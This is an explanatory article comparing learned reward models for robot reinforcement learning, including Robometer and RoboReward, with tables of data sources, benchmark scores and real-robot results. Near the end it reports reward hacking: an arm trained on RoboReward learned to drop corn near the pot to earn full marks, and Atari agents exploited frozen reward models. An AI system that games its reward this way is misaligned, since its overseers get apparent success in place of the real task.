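Expert demonstrations provide the progress labels. The target at frame t of T is t / T, so the sixth of eight frames has a target of 0.75. This requires no human annotation, but it treats a pause or a detour as progress. It also doesn't work for failures. If a robot lifts a cup and then drops it, someone would have to watch the recording to assign each frame a number. A comparison only requires knowing that a successful attempt is better than the failed one.

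The comparison loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the better video, as in earlier methods. Robometer predicts this probability directly, using a part of the network that takes both videos together as input, instead of calculating it with the Bradley-Terry formula. Agents are trained on the progress estimates, so the comparisons influence their reward only through the parts of the network shared by the progress and comparison predictions.

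### Where the comparisons come from

Nobody compared two videos for Robometer. A program builds the pairs in three ways:

- It pairs two attempts at the same task and prefers the success to the failure, or the attempt with the higher progress score.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks, picks the instruction for one of them, and prefers the video that matches.
- It plays part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards, as if the robot had undone its work, and prefers the unedited version.

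Only the first method needs failures. *Robometer*'s appendix lists the sources, which the table groups by how the program knows the outcome.

| Recordings | Number | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly expert robot demonstrations | 846,139 | Assumed success |
| Matching human and robot demonstrations | 35,902 | Assumed success |
| People working in kitchens | 37,030 | Assumed success |
| Simulated successes and failures | 102,202 | Simulator, or noise added to a demonstration |
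| Real robots practising alone (SOAR) | 16,812 | A vision-language model's verdict |
| Automatic tests of robot policies (AutoEval) | 8,677 | An automatic success detector |
| Tests of robot policies by people (RoboArena) | 12,379 | Human progress scores |
| Successes and failures of a Baxter robot | 229 | Labels in the original dataset |

The recordings with human progress scores make up 1.2% of the total. Even for these, people scored one run at a time, and the program turned the scores into comparisons. The first row also contains some such scores, in a set of 45,072 examples borrowed from another project. All other comparisons come from known or assumed outcomes, mismatched instructions and edited video.

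The total of 1,059,370 recordings overstates the number of separate runs. One source contributed 34,098 long recordings, which count as 216,911 because each step of a task also appears as its own recording. Some runs also appear from several camera angles.

People contributed to other parts of the data. They steered the robots in most demonstrations, and the researchers watched ten recordings from each source to mark when the task was finished, because operators often stop the camera late. In some sources, the recordings end too irregularly for this correction to work. The comparison loss made more than 170,000 such recordings usable, because comparing two recordings does not require knowing exactly when the task was finished.

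### A model that grades single rollouts

The borrowed examples come from *RoboReward*, a competing approach in which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with four and eight billion parameters, to grade a whole rollout from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). This approach doesn't require comparing pairs of rollouts, but the models need examples of every grade, and public robot datasets contain mostly successes.

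The researchers therefore turned successes into failures by pairing existing videos with different instructions. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video should get a 5 for that instruction but a lower grade for "place pepper in the shelf". GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, analysed the videos and planned the new instructions. A second language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the grades. The researchers also cut videos short to show partial progress. RoboArena supplied real failures, with progress scores given by people.

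They then compared rewards from three sources on a real robot arm. In each case, the arm started from the same policy and practised for 6,000 steps. The human reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model for robotics.

| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
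| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward thus produced 64% of the improvement that human rewards did on the first task and 88% on the second. These percentages are rough, with only 20 trials per figure.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared learned rewards with a programmed one only in simulation. On three tasks, agents trained on learned progress grades did nearly as well as agents trained on the simulator's own success signal. Agents trained with a model that had learned only to tell success from failure did much worse. These reward models were separate from RoboReward and were trained on labels from the same simulator, so the result doesn't show that RoboReward can replace a hand-written reward on a new task.

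In the same simulator, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Metz and colleagues had found that accuracy predicted policy quality poorly. The results may differ because Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues mainly compared earlier and later versions of one model on the tasks it was learning, whereas Metz and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback.

### What the comparisons add

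Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested reward models on several hundred new recordings from three universities, made in scenes that none of the models had trained on. Three of the six kinds of body in the recordings, which included human hands, were also missing from Robometer's training data. One measure, Kendall's τ, shows how well a model orders failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task:

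τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A τ of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. The other measure is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos.

| Reward model | Order of attempts (τ) | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.55 | 0.93 |
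| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 mini, asked to estimate progress | 0.19 | 0.21 |

RoboReward 4B starts from the same vision-language model as Robometer. With the same data, Robometer's method raises τ from 0.50 to 0.55, and the larger dataset raises it to 0.64. Part of the first gain may come from how τ is calculated, because a model with five grades produces more ties, which add nothing to τ.

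The order is different on RoboReward's own benchmark, where models give a grade from 1 to 5. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 grades on average, Robometer by 0.72 (according to its project page) and RoboReward 4B by 0.85. That benchmark has a weakness too. A person checked every label but saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for it at the same time, and the researchers discarded rejected examples. This may help to explain why GPT-5 mini came second of 22 models, with an error of 0.69, ahead of the larger GPT-5. On the examples that human evaluators had scored, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.86.

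Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested what the comparisons contribute by training a version of Robometer without them. They also tested a version with comparisons but no failed attempts, so the comparisons came only from mismatched instructions and rewound videos. The gap in the table is the difference in final reward between successful and failed attempts.

| Training | τ, new real recordings | Gap | τ, simulated tasks | Gap |
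|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons, no failures | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

When trained without comparisons, the model gives a failed attempt on a real robot almost the same final reward as a successful one. It has seen only demonstrations in which later frames mean more progress, so little in its training teaches it to score failures lower. On the real recordings, 70% of the total gain in τ came before the researchers added any failures. Rewound videos mattered most, and τ fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when the researchers left out only these.

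On the real recordings, the correlation with time was almost the same without comparisons (0.93) as with everything included (0.94). A test that uses only successful videos would therefore have missed the problem.

Robometer also performs much better without the Bradley-Terry formula. In the appendix, a version that scored each video separately and compared the scores reached a τ of only 0.33. The researchers think the network benefits from seeing one video while judging the other.

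### Training real robots

In the hardest test, a robot arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm started with π₀, a general robot policy already trained on many demonstrations, which succeeded at the task 20% of the time. The reward model supplied the reward and detected when an attempt had succeeded, while a person only reset the scene. After about 40 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded in 85% of 20 trials with Robometer as the reward model and 55% with RoboReward 4B.

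In a second task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Luck could partly explain the first task's result (17 successes against 11), but is much less likely to explain the second's (14 against 4).

False positives account for much of the difference. During practice with the bowl, Robometer predicted success 18 times and was right every time. RoboReward predicted it 51 times and was wrong 45 times, often because the arm had moved some other object. Robometer's training data includes pairs with mismatched instructions, which teach it to reject attempts like these.

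The researchers still set part of the reward by hand, an added constant that comparisons do not determine. Progress estimates are never negative, so an agent rewarded only with them could collect more reward by hovering just short of success than by finishing, which ends the attempt. In the bowl task, the researchers subtracted 1 at every step until the attempt succeeded. Each step before success then gives a reward of at most 0, so delaying success cannot increase the total.

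Robometer also helped a robot arm learn from stored recordings, many of them failures, even though its training data included no arms of that type. Across two tasks, success rates were on average 2.4 times those with the best alternative reward. None of these tests included rewards given by a human, so they don't show how Robometer's rewards compare with a human viewer's.

### Spreading a few human answers over many pairs

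A general model learns what completing a task looks like rather than what a particular person prefers. The method of Luu and colleagues instead relies on a person's judgements, using a few human answers to guess thousands more. It matches judged clips to unjudged ones using optimal transport, which finds the matching that makes the total visual difference between clips as small as possible.

Suppose a person preferred clip W to clip L, and the program wants to guess the answer for clips A and B. Each judged clip ships a total of 0.5, and each new clip receives 0.5. The cheapest plan might be:

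| | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| From W | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From L | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that A is better is the match with the pair W and L minus the match with the reversed pair:

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15.

The largest possible value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With several judged pairs, the program adds up their evidence. It discards guesses with scores close to zero. Simpler methods, such as copying the answer from the most similar judged pair, led to worse policies.

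In tests on a real robot arm, the program guessed answers for 2,000 pairs of banana clips and 3,000 pairs of drawer clips. A reward model trained only on the few human banana answers gave high rewards to part of a failed attempt, while a model also trained on the guessed answers clearly separated failure from success.

The weakness is that the method must match every new clip to the judged clips that look most like it, even if the new clip shows a kind of failure nobody has judged. Discarding low scores removes ambiguous matches but not wrong matches with high scores. Luu and colleagues warn that biases in the video network may carry over into the reward and the policy.

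### Comparisons made by vision-language models

A vision-language model can also compare recordings directly. Accuracy depends heavily on which model is used and the visual input it gets.

Müller and Kudenko measured this for two small models on seven simulated tasks. They took 100 images per task, showed each model every pair in both orders, and calculated the right answers from the positions of the gripper and the object. Robometer measured how often its model and GPT-5 mini agreed with the researchers' quality labels for their own recordings.

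| Model | What it compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) | Single images, four tabletop tasks | 48–59% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | Single images, three kitchen tasks | 60–75% |
| GPT-5 mini | Final frames of two attempts | 55.5% |
| Robometer | Videos of two attempts | 82.5% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-5 mini's task was harder because it was given only the last frame of each attempt, and newer models may do better. Robometer's figure ranged from 75% to 90% across the six sets of recordings.

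Many of Ovis2's errors come from preferring whichever image is second, which it did 94% of the time in the window-opening task. This bias is less harmful than it seems, because if a model prefers the second image in both orders, its two answers contradict each other, and a reward model trained on both gives the images equal rewards. The answers are wasted, but they don't mislead the agent. A model that consistently preferred a gripper hovering over an object to one holding it would be more harmful, even with a better overall score.

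Models trained for robotics also make errors that a person would spot at once. In tests by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

### Replacing the human viewer

Robometer trained on 416,000 comparisons, 64 pairs at a time for 6,500 steps, in about two days on four graphics processors. At 750 comparisons per hour, the rate assumed for Atari labellers, people would need about 555 hours just to watch them. Many of these pairs are easy to rank, so a human answer on a close pair is more informative than the average comparison here. But once the model is trained, a new task requires only a one-sentence description.

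When the researchers gave Robometer a brief instruction to make coffee, its progress estimate stalled or fell during a successful attempt. The estimate rose steadily when the instruction spelled out the steps.

A reward model also applies the same standard to every video, whereas human labellers tire and their criteria shift. But its mistakes are just as consistent, so an agent can learn to exploit them. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot, and the arm trained on it often dropped corn elsewhere in the dish rack. Robometer showed no such problem with the bowl, but that test covered only 40 minutes of practice with an unchanging reward model. The Atari agents that learned to exploit frozen reward models trained for far longer.

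Errors can also pass from one model to the next. GPT-5 mini graded the examples used to train RoboReward, and Robometer's data includes the same examples. The researchers also used a version of Qwen3-VL to filter out wrong labels in the recordings of robots that practised alone, which removed 45% of those recordings. Robometer starts from the same version of Qwen3-VL, so any misjudgement in it could survive the filter and reappear in the finished model. A few hundred independent human answers might reveal such an error, but more data of this kind would not.

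Preferences about style are harder to transfer. Robometer's training pairs are mostly ranked by how well the robot fulfils the instruction, so the model would rate two successful ways of picking up a bag of chips about equally. A user who wants the bag held by the edges could add that to the instruction, but only after realising that it matters.

A reward model gets no more information from a recording than a person does. Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER*, the documentation for a ready-made version of the model, lists the lack of data on contact forces and object positions among the model's limitations. In a test on 100 recordings of seven tasks, Robometer on average caught 77% of failed or incomplete attempts and wrongly flagged 30% of successful ones. For folding a towel, where mistakes are subtle, it caught only 54%.

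Users can adapt the model to recordings it handles badly. On a separate collection of robot failures, most of them simulated, eight hours of further training on one graphics processor raised its τ from 0.44 to 0.79. That collection came with labels, but somebody would have to provide them for a new kind of robot or an unusual goal.
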